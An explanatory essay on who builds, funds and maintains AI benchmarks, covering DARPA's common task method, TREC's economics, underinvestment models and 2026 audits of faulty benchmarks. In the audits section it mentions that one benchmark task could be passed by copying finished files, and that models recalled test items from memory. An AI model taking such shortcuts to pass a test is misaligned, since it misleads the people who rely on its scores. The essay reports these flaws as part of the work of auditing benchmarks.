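# Who keeps AI benchmarks, who pays for them, and how their scores become agreed reference points

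## What a shared benchmark is and what it does for a field

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that a community uses to compare systems. Researchers at different universities and companies run their systems on the same tasks, score them the same way and publish the results side by side. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the idea to 1959, when Bill Highleyman, who worked on machine reading of handwriting, mailed his data to other researchers. The practice took hold in the late 1980s, and a new method in machine learning is now judged largely by whether it beats the best earlier score. Other sciences have adopted the practice. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that predict protein structure, which had far outperformed every earlier method on CASP, a benchmark that dates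 from 1994.

Somebody has to build such a test, pay for it, correct its mistakes and persuade competitors to accept the results. One group of American officials was the first to do all of this, and their approach explains much of the vocabulary and many of the expectations that people still bring to benchmarks.

### The parts of a benchmark

A small benchmark might consist of 500 programming problems. Each problem is a *task* that describes a function for an AI system to write, such as one that sorts a list of dates. Together, the problems form the *test set*. Each comes with several unit tests, short programs that call the function on particular inputs and check what it returns. The *metric* is the rule for calculating a system's score. Here it is the share of problems for which the system's code passes every unit test, so a system that solves 300 problems scores 60%. A *leaderboard* is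 the public ranking of systems by their scores. The *custodian* is the body that decides what the benchmark tests, holds any hidden items, corrects the benchmark and publishes results.

To run a language model on this test, someone must write the prompt, decide whether the model may run its code and read the error messages, and set the number of attempts. The prompts, tools, software and limits used in a run are together called the *harness*. The same model will usually score quite differently with one attempt per problem and no way to run its code than with ten attempts and an interpreter.

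Developers train systems on examples, and a system trained on the 500 problems can simply reproduce the answers. A custodian may therefore withhold the items from developers, which makes them a *held-out test set*. *Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, because developers gather training text from the web, where people post problems and solutions.

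What a score can support is partly a question of statistics. For a system f and n test items, Freiesleben and Zezulka define the measured error as

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ the correct answer, and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. In the programming example the penalty is 0 if the code passes and 1 if it fails, so a score of 60% is a measured error of 0.4. That figure is a fair estimate of how the system would do on new problems of the same kind if the items are independent of the system (contamination breaks this), if they are independent random draws from one population of problems, and if there are enough of them. With 500 items and a score of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, and a rival at 62% has not clearly done better. Leaderboards rarely carry error bars, as Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years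 of evaluation*, complain. Random sampling is a weak spot too, since people who write a benchmark tend to pick problems that strike them as interesting or hard.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers once used to try out new techniques, was saturated long ago, and current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. Three systems that solve 492, 494 and 495 of the 500 problems are practically tied, and a few faulty unit tests could reverse their order.

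*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. An employer who consults the programming leaderboard wants to know which system can do a programmer's job, but writing short functions leaves out most of that job, such as reading other people's code, working out what a customer meant, and deciding what to leave alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the problem as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measurements M(F) yield the conclusion I only together with further assumptions A. Those assumptions need their own evidence, which a larger test set will not supply.

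### How DARPA came to pay for scores

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, paid for much of early AI research and for a long time asked for little in return. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with language researchers. Senior researchers remember "patient money" that came without deliverables, and toy demonstrations that people judged by eye. One recalled the performance metric as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before." Researchers promised much more than they delivered. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system.

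Funders lost patience with speech and translation research first. John Pierce of Bell Labs chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to cut its support for machine translation, and in 1969 he criticised speech recognition research in a published letter. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), a set of slides from the Linguistic Data Consortium, quotes his charge that people had spent a great deal of money and time without gaining sure knowledge, so the work was "an experience, not an experiment". Pierce added that glamour blinded the recipients of the funds as much as the funders. DARPA funded one speech programme into the mid-1970s, then stopped for about ten years.

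Kenneth Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s. He and Hestness describe a pyramid system at the time, in which each grant proposal promised more than the last. At the end of each round, researchers declared the old problems solved and moved on to harder ones. When Church set out to work on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on), colleagues told him that all of syntax was already solved.

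DARPA returned to speech research around 1986, and in the following years Charles Wayne, a programme manager there, organised the work around a shared public task, shared data, a fixed metric and a neutral scorer. This approach became known as the *common task method*. Each round began with a written task definition and a numerical target. Teams received the same recordings or texts, with human annotations, and worked in parallel. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, then scored every system on material that the teams had not seen. For speech, the usual metric was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker said. The teams then met at a workshop, where each had to reveal its methods to the sponsor and its rivals as the results came out.

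Each party had its own reason to take part. Wayne needed an argument for the budget that would hold up with people who remembered Pierce, and a falling error rate measured by an outsider was one. Church and Hestness think that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. NIST specialised in measurement and had not entered a speech recogniser, so it stood to gain from scoring correctly and had little to gain from who won. The competitors wanted grants and data that no single team could afford to collect. In exchange, they gave up the choice of problem and the secrecy of their methods. Sharing methods put winners at a disadvantage, because other teams could copy their techniques before the next round, but it also gave losing teams their reason to come back.

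The scheme's main benefit was probably unintended. According to a 2011 session abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the method began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud" and turned out to be very good at spreading techniques and lowering barriers to entry. A newcomer with the data and the scoring rule could show in one round that an unfashionable idea worked. This became more useful as the field grew. Several researchers in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* remember a field so small that everyone knew everyone, and some of them think benchmarks later spread because personal acquaintance could no longer hold the field together.

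In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that most sciences judge work "organically", through peer review and slow adoption, and weigh accuracy against explanation, simplicity and theoretical interest. Benchmarking replaced that with one number. They credit it with much of the field's later speed, but argue that it also discouraged exploration and helped ever-larger deep learning models crowd out other approaches. It is hard to tell how much of either effect came from the scoring, since cheap computing and large data sets arrived in the same decades, and Koch and Peterson themselves give those a large part in deep learning's success.

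### The Message Understanding Conferences

A common score requires people to agree on what counts as success, and a contest can force them to agree. DARPA started the Message Understanding Conferences in 1987 to encourage work on information extraction, in which a program reads a text and fills in a form about it. At the first conference, the texts were military reports on fleet operations, and teams chose their own output formats, so there was no common answer key to mark them against. From the second conference on, the organisers prescribed the form. In 1991 and 1992, the texts were news reports on terrorism in Latin America, and typical fields were the time and place of an event, its cause, the agent and the consequences.

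Because every system filled in the same form, the organisers could count both wrong entries and missing ones. *Precision* is the share of a system's entries that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the facts belonging in the form that the system entered correctly. Suppose the reports contain 100 such facts. System A fills 50 fields and gets 40 right, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. System B fills 120 fields and gets 60 right, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 60%. An analyst who will act on every entry would want A, while one who must not miss an attack would want B.

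A ranking needs a single number, usually the F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A scores 53% and B scores 55%, so B wins by a small margin that depends entirely on weighting the two kinds of error equally. Church and Hestness point out that different research communities have settled on different single figures. The choice can't be settled by mathematics, so rivals have to agree on a figure before they know whom it favours. Later conferences could add fields and new tasks because that agreement was already in place.

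### The Text Retrieval Conference and what it returned

Research on document search, by contrast, had used shared tests since the 1960s, but with tiny document collections. In 1990 or 1991 Wayne asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to build a large collection for a DARPA programme. She proposed releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop on the results. The first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) took place in 1992, with 28 groups taking part and a collection of about 750,000 documents. The largest collection in common use before then had held about 12,000.

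No one could read 750,000 documents for every query to decide which were relevant, so NIST used the competing systems to narrow the search. Each system returned a ranked list, NIST pooled the top of every list, and human assessors judged only the pool. Documents that no system ranked highly counted as irrelevant, which makes recall an estimate, but this method made an answer key affordable. NIST's *Shared data and community evaluations* says the institute could absorb a cost "beyond individual research teams" and make the benefit available to everyone.

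In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to find out what its TREC programme had been worth. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) compared the years from 1991 to 2009 with a hypothetical history in which no public agency had supported TREC. They asked researchers directly how much value they had drawn from its collections, methods and workshops, a technique economists call contingent valuation. Of the 404 people who replied, 93 worked in the United States. The 28 at American companies represented 58% of what US firms spent on retrieval research in 2008.

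| | Respondents only | Extrapolated to other US organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, 1991–2009 (2009 dollars) | $105 million | $153 million |
| Costs to sponsors and users (2009 dollars) | $30 million | $30 million |
| Benefits discounted at 7% a year | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs discounted at 7% a year | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

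The people who benefited made these estimates themselves, for something they had received almost free, and the programme's owner commissioned the study. But the lower ratio leaves out everyone who did not reply, and both ratios leave out the people who use search engines. TREC would have failed to cover its costs only if respondents had overstated their gains more than threefold.

A more famous figure from the same study deserves less trust. Respondents guessed, on average, that web users in 2009 could find the information they needed 215% faster than in 1999, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues calculated from these two averages that, without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on web searches over the decade. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC to the RTI team for its effect on retrieval research. But he added that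 it had influenced web search less from the early 2000s on (most of the period the estimate covers), because its collections had not kept pace in size with those that search companies used.

The collections themselves provide better evidence of progress. One group reran each year's version of its search system, SMART, on the original 1992 material and found gains of 20% to 25% a year on average up to 1997. A fixed test can also show that progress has stopped. In 2009 Timothy Armstrong and three colleagues reviewed a decade of published improvements on TREC's older search task and concluded that they did not add up to a substantial advance.

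### Reference points

The DARPA contests produced better systems, and also results that competitors could stop arguing about. A *reference point* is a score that rivals accept as showing what a system can or cannot do, each knowing that the others accept it. This requires that the test stay the same for everybody and that everybody know the conditions under which the system was tested, including the harness.

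The last requirement matters because two laboratories may each privately think a score fair, but if each expects the other to dispute it, neither can base an agreement or a public claim on it. Church's work on part-of-speech tagging is a small example of the difference between private belief and open agreement. He and Hestness write that by 1988 "Everyone knew what everyone knew (but was not saying)", which was that supposedly solved problems were not solved. This knowledge changed nothing while nobody could voice it safely. Church was nervous about presenting work on such a humble problem at that year's main computational linguistics conference, but the audience welcomed a program that worked and could stand up to a credible evaluation.

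At Wayne's regular workshops, all the teams sat in one room and heard NIST's figures and each other's explanations, so nobody could later doubt what the others had been told. Because the teams had entered under written rules, they also had little ground to reject those rules after losing. They had a further reason to accept the results because one agency controlled the grants. Competitors without a common funder need some other reason, and many of today's headline scores for AI models don't provide one.

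A field can accept a test that is not valid. Church and Hestness name this problem after Jack Godfrey, who saw a large gap between how well systems did in academic contests and how well they did on the real tasks of sponsors in government and industry. Every team in a speech contest could agree on the word error rates and the winner, and the sponsor could still find the winning system useless on its own recordings.

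## Why too little is spent on making benchmarks valid and keeping them so

DARPA sponsored Charles Wayne's contests because it wanted the answers and could pay for them. The AI benchmarks that make headlines today come from university groups, non-profits, data companies and the AI developers themselves. These organizations pay for work that mostly benefits others, and economists have long argued that people in that position spend too little on it.

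### The public-good argument

A *public good*, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider can't easily withhold from people who haven't paid. A published benchmark is close to being one. One laboratory can run the test without stopping another from running it, and once the scores are published, a hospital choosing software or an official drafting a rule can read them for free.

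Benchmarks wear out because models improve until they saturate the test, test items leak into training data, and developers tune their models to the test's format. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that succeeded an easier set called GLUE. Systems outscored humans on SuperGLUE within eighteen months. Anyone who wants valid measurement therefore has to keep paying for it, and more often when AI progresses faster.

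The maker of a benchmark receives only part of the benchmark's value. A university group earns citations and perhaps a grant, and a data company earns publicity. Neither can charge the investor who avoided a loss or the rival laboratory that learned which of its methods worked. A maker that considers only its own return will stop improving the test while more work would still be worth more to everyone combined than it costs, and it will stop sooner if its share of the value is smaller.

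### A model of a test that wears out

Esposito and Zhang put this argument into equations. A system has a true quality q that nobody observes directly, and the public sees only its score s:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is systematic bias, such as the boost a model gets from having seen the answers, ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity. Because B divides the noise, a less valid test produces a less precise score. If ε has variance σ² and is independent of the other terms, the spread of scores around a given true quality is

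Var(s | q) = Var(ξ) + σ²/B²

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points when validity is 1, 2 points when validity is 10, and 4 points if validity then drops to 5. A 3-point gap between two rivals would mean something when the standard deviation is 2 points, but little when it is 4.

Validity depends on how well the individual items separate the leading systems:

B = Σ ωⱼ · φ(θⱼ − c) · (1 − zⱼ)

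Each item j has a weight ωⱼ, a difficulty θⱼ and an exposure zⱼ between 0 and 1, which measures how far developers or their models can predict the item. The capability of the best systems is c. The function φ peaks at zero, so an item is most useful when its difficulty matches that capability. Items that every system solves, or that every system fails, contribute almost nothing. An item with an exposure of 0.5 loses half its contribution. If the leading systems all solve the same 450 of a benchmark's 500 problems, they can differ only on the other 50, so a comparison between them is about as precise as a 50-item test.

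The equations simplify in important ways. On a real saturated test, scores bunch near the top rather than scattering more widely as the equations imply, though the noise still grows relative to the true differences. Greater validity also leaves the bias term ξ unchanged, so a maker could fill a test with items of the right difficulty and still have a biased test.

To keep validity steady, a benchmark's maker must keep adding items near the frontier. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because the writer of a hard item must know a field deeply, understand how AI models fail, and be able to settle an answer that experts might dispute. They argue that ten thousand ordinary annotators can't replace a hundred such people, because the annotators would mostly write items that the best models already solve.

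The model ends with two conditions for how much to invest. Let I be investment, C(I) its cost and V(B) the value of validity to society as a whole. Society does best by investing until the last unit of spending brings in exactly what it costs:

V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private maker captures only a fraction α of the value, so it stops when

α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Since α is less than 1, the maker stops sooner.

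Suppose a benchmark with B units of validity is worth 20√B to society, and each unit costs 1. Society's net gain is largest at B = 100, where the value of one more unit, 10/√B, equals its cost. A maker who captures 30% of the value gains only 3/√B from one more unit, so it stops at B = 9. The larger benchmark would be worth 200 and cost 100, a net gain to society of 100, while the smaller one yields 60 − 9 = 51. The maker's choice is still sensible, because it earns 18 − 9 = 9 from the smaller benchmark and would lose 40 on the larger one.

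The shortfall is 91% partly because the model uses a square root for society's value. If that value were instead 100 times the natural logarithm of validity, the optimum would still be 100 units, but the same maker would supply 30. The model therefore shows the direction of the error but not its size, and Esposito and Zhang list the value of α among the open questions.

Esposito and Zhang's paper also warrants caution because it recommends spending more on what micro1 sells, which is expert labour for training and testing AI systems. The company hosts the paper on its website and lists Mark Esposito, the lead author, as its chief economist. The paper's evidence that such labour is scarce comes from micro1's own records of more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. This premium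 was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjustment for field, credentials and experience. These figures are decent evidence that work requiring more difficult judgment is paid more, but they don't establish that pay rises ever more steeply with difficulty, or whether anyone spends too little on benchmarks. The paper's underinvestment result doesn't depend on these data, since it follows from α being less than 1.

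### What a frontier benchmark costs

Public figures on what benchmarks cost are scattered and mostly informal. Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks. In its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host speaks of spending "millions of dollars" on the newest tests, and Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, guesses that the developer OpenAI spent millions on GDPval, a set of self-contained office tasks. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, offered $500,000 in prizes and drew on more than 1,000 experts, according to *Every Benchmark is Broken*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

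Most of the money pays for the time of experts who could be doing other work. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, several experts reviewed each question, and specialists in other sciences tried to answer it. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks this effort is why GPQA lasted about two years, longer than easier tests. A typical problem in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Someone must also invent each problem and someone must check it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says the organisation approached several potential funders before OpenAI paid for the work.

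A maker can spend all this and still finish too late. Adamczewski was the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. He expected it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before it came out. Although he had some help from collaborators, he thinks three full-time engineers would have sped the work up a lot. This is a direct report of a shortage, though people who build things usually want more staff.

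Running a test costs money too. Epoch AI allows a model up to a million tokens (word fragments the model reads or writes) on each FrontierMath problem, and the hardest MirrorCode runs used hundreds of millions or more. Human grading adds to the cost. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes experts who gathered at Harvard for two days to judge proofs by AI systems, a shortened version of a review that usually takes a journal half a year or more.

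Software can replace some of those graders. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 unsolved problems for which models must write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. But if someone has translated a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, the computer will accept a proof of the wrong statement. Epoch AI took 50 of the translations from existing work and had an AI system write the other 18, and it warns that errors may remain.

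### Errors that surfaced late

Much of the evidence of neglect comes from three audits in 2026. Two cover the programming benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each task, taken from the history of a real software project, requires a model to fix a bug or add a feature, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI published these audits in February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Between the two, Epoch AI announced a corrected set of mathematics problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

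| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the errors | OpenAI, which had assembled the set | OpenAI, which used the test | Epoch AI, which built the test |
| Time since release | 18 months | About 10 months | 19 months for the original set |
| Method | Engineers reviewed problems that a model often failed | Software flagged tasks; AI agents and engineers checked them | AI-assisted review, then human review |
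| Share with errors | 59.4% of 138 problems | 27.4% or 34.1% of 731 public tasks | 42% of 350 problems |
| Known effort | At least 828 individual reviews | 1,430 individual reviews by engineers, plus the agents' work | About a month from the first public notice to the corrected release |

OpenAI didn't say what either audit cost, so the number of reviews has to serve as a rough measure. For SWE-bench Verified, it said only that finding the faults took "multiple extensive human labeling campaigns".

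In 2024 OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to fix faults in the original SWE-bench. Engineers checked 1,699 of the original problems, with three reviewers for each, and OpenAI kept 500. Serious faults remained after more than 5,000 reviews. For the 2026 audit, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers looked at each. In 35.5% of them, the hidden tests required details that the task had never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work outside the task. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

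The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. Even so, a model that failed only those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty tests therefore accounted for most of the remaining gap to a perfect score. OpenAI also used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark, and each reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. The Google model did so when given only a problem's identification number.

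Reviewing only the failures misses the opposite kind of error, in which bad work passes. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, paid four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects to review solutions that the automatic grader had accepted. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. An earlier Epoch AI review had called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low", but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

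In February OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. OpenAI withdrew the advice five months later. Its software had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and in a parallel review engineers judged 249 broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, the sound ones make up only 72.6% of the test, so at least 7 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. If 249 are broken, at least 14 points did. Some of these passes occurred because hidden tests checked too little and accepted incomplete work. The rest may be due to lucky guesses, memory, or reviewers judging tasks too harshly.

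When Epoch AI gave a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second human review, it found errors in about 1 in 20. But in May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By 12 June it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

These errors had affected what people said about AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) reported that models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and treated that share as a guide to what they could do. The unsolved 43% is almost the same as the share of problems later found to be faulty. These may not be the same problems, but many of the unsolved ones may have been impossible for anyone to solve because the answer key was wrong.

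The scores after the correction fit that reading. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy article based partly on secondary leaderboards, reports that scores rose while the models' order stayed much the same, with GPT-5.5 going from about 35% to 72.5% on the hardest tier. Epoch AI had corrected 12 of that tier's 50 problems and removed 7. If the model had solved 18 problems before and gained all 12 corrected ones, it would have 30 out of 43, or 70%, so the repairs alone could account for most of the increase.

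Finding a benchmark's errors late doesn't prove that anyone spent too little on checking it, since the tools for finding errors have improved. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, rated the tests in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The benchmark's makers had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task, but Opus 4.5 did not exist then. The model flagged 15 tasks, of which the author judged two to be false alarms and lacked the expertise to judge three more. One faulty task asked a model to recover lost changes to a website, but the model could pass by copying the finished files from a folder it could read. The author reports that the audit didn't take long, and discloses a fellowship at Fulcrum, which makes a tool for such audits. OpenAI likewise writes that AI has made flaws easier to find than they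 were even a short time ago. Part of the delay in finding errors was therefore technical, but that is a weaker excuse for benchmarks published now.

### Plenty of tests, little upkeep

A sceptic can point out that benchmarks don't seem scarce, since new ones appear constantly and AI developers and data companies pay for many of them. Burnham calls this "a golden age of benchmarking". He and Adamczewski accept that tests are getting more expensive, but they expect the benefits to keep pace, because knowing what a system can do matters more as systems become more powerful. Adamczewski argues that if every existing test were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated test could charge a huge premium. Burnham suggests judging benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue, which would make even several million dollars look small.

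This is a good reason to expect that people will keep making benchmarks, but the public-good argument is about how valid those benchmarks are and who maintains them. If the value of validity doubles in the worked example, the optimum rises from 100 units to 400, and the maker's supply rises from 9 to 36. Halving the cost, as AI audits might, has the same effect. In both cases the test gets better, but the maker still supplies 9% of the optimum.

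Researchers also gain more from releasing a benchmark, which brings them a paper and attention, than from correcting its answer key later. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes researchers who fix a few early problems and then leave a benchmark "to rot". The same incentive affects how makers find test items. Both SWE-bench sets take tasks from old code changes, which are plentiful and already come with tests. Programmers wrote those tests to check one particular change, so the tests often reject other correct solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, which would cost more per task. Expert authors and prize money aren't enough by themselves, though. Humanity's Last Exam had both, but after its release, researchers at the laboratory FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

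Large users do pay for some upkeep. OpenAI audited two public coding tests because it uses coding scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and everyone else got the results free. But a developer has most reason to look for errors that lower its own scores, and the February audit began with problems that an OpenAI model kept failing. A developer can also build private tests and keep the whole benefit, which fixes the underspending for that developer but leaves outsiders with nothing they can check. According to Esposito and Zhang, businesses that distrust public scores each run their own trials, at great combined expense, without building up a shared stock of tests. A few organisations have begun to pay for criticism of benchmarks. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) advertised for a researcher to publish reviews of other people's benchmarks.

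Burnham argues that a saturated benchmark is still useful, even if models saturate it on the day it comes out, because it establishes that they can do those tasks. Esposito and Zhang's model can't accommodate this objection. It counts validity only as the power to separate the leading systems, so a test that all of them pass has no value in its equations. But for a buyer who wants to know whether any system can do a job, a saturated test is still worth maintaining. A wrong answer key harms that buyer more than nearly identical scores do, because it can make a task that models have already mastered look out of reach.

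## How careful design and upkeep can be rewarded

Many benchmark makers are university researchers, who work largely for *scientific credit*, or recognition from other researchers. Credit comes as publications, citations and awards, which help researchers get jobs and grants. Companies and outside experts respond more to money and publicity. Any of these rewards may give someone a reason to make a benchmark, but not to make it valid or maintain it.

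### Publication

"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", a 2021 paper by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google, is based on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. Nearly all had seen bad data cause trouble later in a project, but careful data work brought little recognition compared with building models.

The same year, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the largest in AI) opened a Datasets and Benchmarks Track for work that often didn't fit among the usual papers on algorithms. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) lists 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, the latest public figure. In 2024 the track accepted 25.3% of submissions, or about 460 papers, close to the main conference's 25.8%. One of the conference's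 four best papers in 2025 came from the track (NeurIPS, 2025). At this conference, at least, a benchmark paper probably now helps a career about as much as a paper on a new method.

It is less certain whether the track rewards good benchmarks, because its chairs find them hard to judge. A dataset is seldom technically wrong in the way a paper on a new algorithm can be, and it is partly a matter of taste whether a first test for a small field is worth more than another test for a popular one. Reviewers therefore gave the papers high and similar scores, and the chairs also asked senior reviewers to rank them.

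Since 2021 authors have had to submit a plan for hosting and maintaining their data. In 2025 NeurIPS tightened the rules by requiring them to put datasets in a lasting public repository and describe them in Croissant, a standard format that software can read. In a survey after that round, 11% of respondents said they had reviewed the paper without inspecting the data. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and conscientious reviewers were probably more likely to, so the true share may be higher. The hosting rules keep files online, which helps anyone who later looks for mistakes, but they don't require anyone to correct them. A maintenance plan is only a promise, because the paper is published before most of the upkeep begins.

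The track has mostly rewarded new material. In 2025, 84% of accepted papers introduced new datasets, though the track also published some criticism, including a large review of benchmark validity. NeurIPS (2026) has since renamed it the Evaluations & Datasets Track and explicitly invited audits, reproductions, negative results and refinements of existing tests. Under the 2026 rules, reviewers by default don't see authors' names, and anyone submitting a benchmark must include working code. Authors were due to hear about their 2026 submissions on 24 September, so it is too early to know how many audits were accepted.

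A researcher who finds a hundred wrong answers in someone else's benchmark now has a clear way to publish that work, but a maintainer who answers complaints, fixes a dozen items and reruns the old models still produces nothing that resembles a paper.

### What citations reward

A paper earns most of its credit after publication, through citations, and citations mainly follow use. A team with a new model runs and cites the tests that earlier teams ran so that it can compare its model with theirs. A more valid test with no past scores is less useful for this comparison. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), developers also commonly introduce a benchmark together with a model, and if the model becomes popular, the benchmark spreads with it. Correcting the benchmark later earns little extra credit, because people who use the corrected version can keep citing the original paper.

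MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, became a standard test of language models despite its many errors. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found errors in 6.49% of all MMLU questions and in 57% of the virology questions analysed.

One example can't show what citations reward in general. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the argument on 31 safety benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024. These covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads) and hallucination (false statements a model presents as fact). Two researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's published code, stopping after four hours if it still didn't work. They got 21 to work, but only 12 without repairs.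 Common faults were incompatible software versions and references to folders that didn't exist.

Chu and colleagues then compared citations per day with features of each benchmark and its authors. The strongest link was with author fame, measured by the h-index of the best-known author, which is the largest number h for which that person has h papers with at least h citations each. The rank correlation between this h-index and citations per day was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Papers with runnable code also gathered citations faster than papers with no public code. Neither frequent maintenance nor cleanly written code, as rated by standard checking software, was significantly related to citations.

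So users seem to favour benchmarks that run and that come from well-known people. The study doesn't directly test whether they favour validity, because tidy code can still mark answers against a wrong key. It also covers only 27 public code repositories, too few for a correlation below about 0.4 to count as significant, so it could have missed a moderate reward for maintenance. Prominent researchers might also make better tests, which would help explain why users favour their benchmarks. Chu and colleagues found no significant relation between authors' prominence and the quality of their code, which weakens that explanation without ruling it out.

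### Published ratings

A published rating might separate careful benchmarks from careless ones if citations don't. For *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 criteria from earlier literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. They applied these to 24 benchmarks, 16 of which were for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots). At least two team members scored each benchmark, giving it 15 points for a criterion it fully met, 10 for one it partly met, 5 if its makers only mentioned the issue, and 0 otherwise. The team averaged the points separately for design, implementation, documentation and maintenance, and treated an average of 10 as reasonably good.

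The benchmarks varied widely in quality, and commonly used ones had significant problems. Most of the 24 did not report whether differences between scores were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to replicate.

A benchmark that fully meets two-thirds of the criteria and ignores the rest averages 10, which Reuel and colleagues read as a sign that a benchmark at least partly meets all of them. The criteria lean towards what an outsider can check. Several design criteria cover whether the makers defined the ability they were testing, described how to interpret a score, and involved subject experts. A benchmark could meet all of these and still contain many wrong answers. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out some important properties that are hard to verify or depend on context, such as how easily a developer can raise a score without improving the underlying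 ability.

BetterBench gives some reward for upkeep. Its maintenance criteria cover whether the makers check that the code still runs, offer a way to report problems and name a person to contact. Its website can also revise a rating after the makers update a benchmark, so those who repair an old test may see its rating improve.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at construct validity. The review began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search and an AI model reduced these to 522, and 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The experts recorded what each paper claimed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what evidence supported its conclusions.

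Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, but the reviewers set a low bar and counted papers whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured what users wanted.

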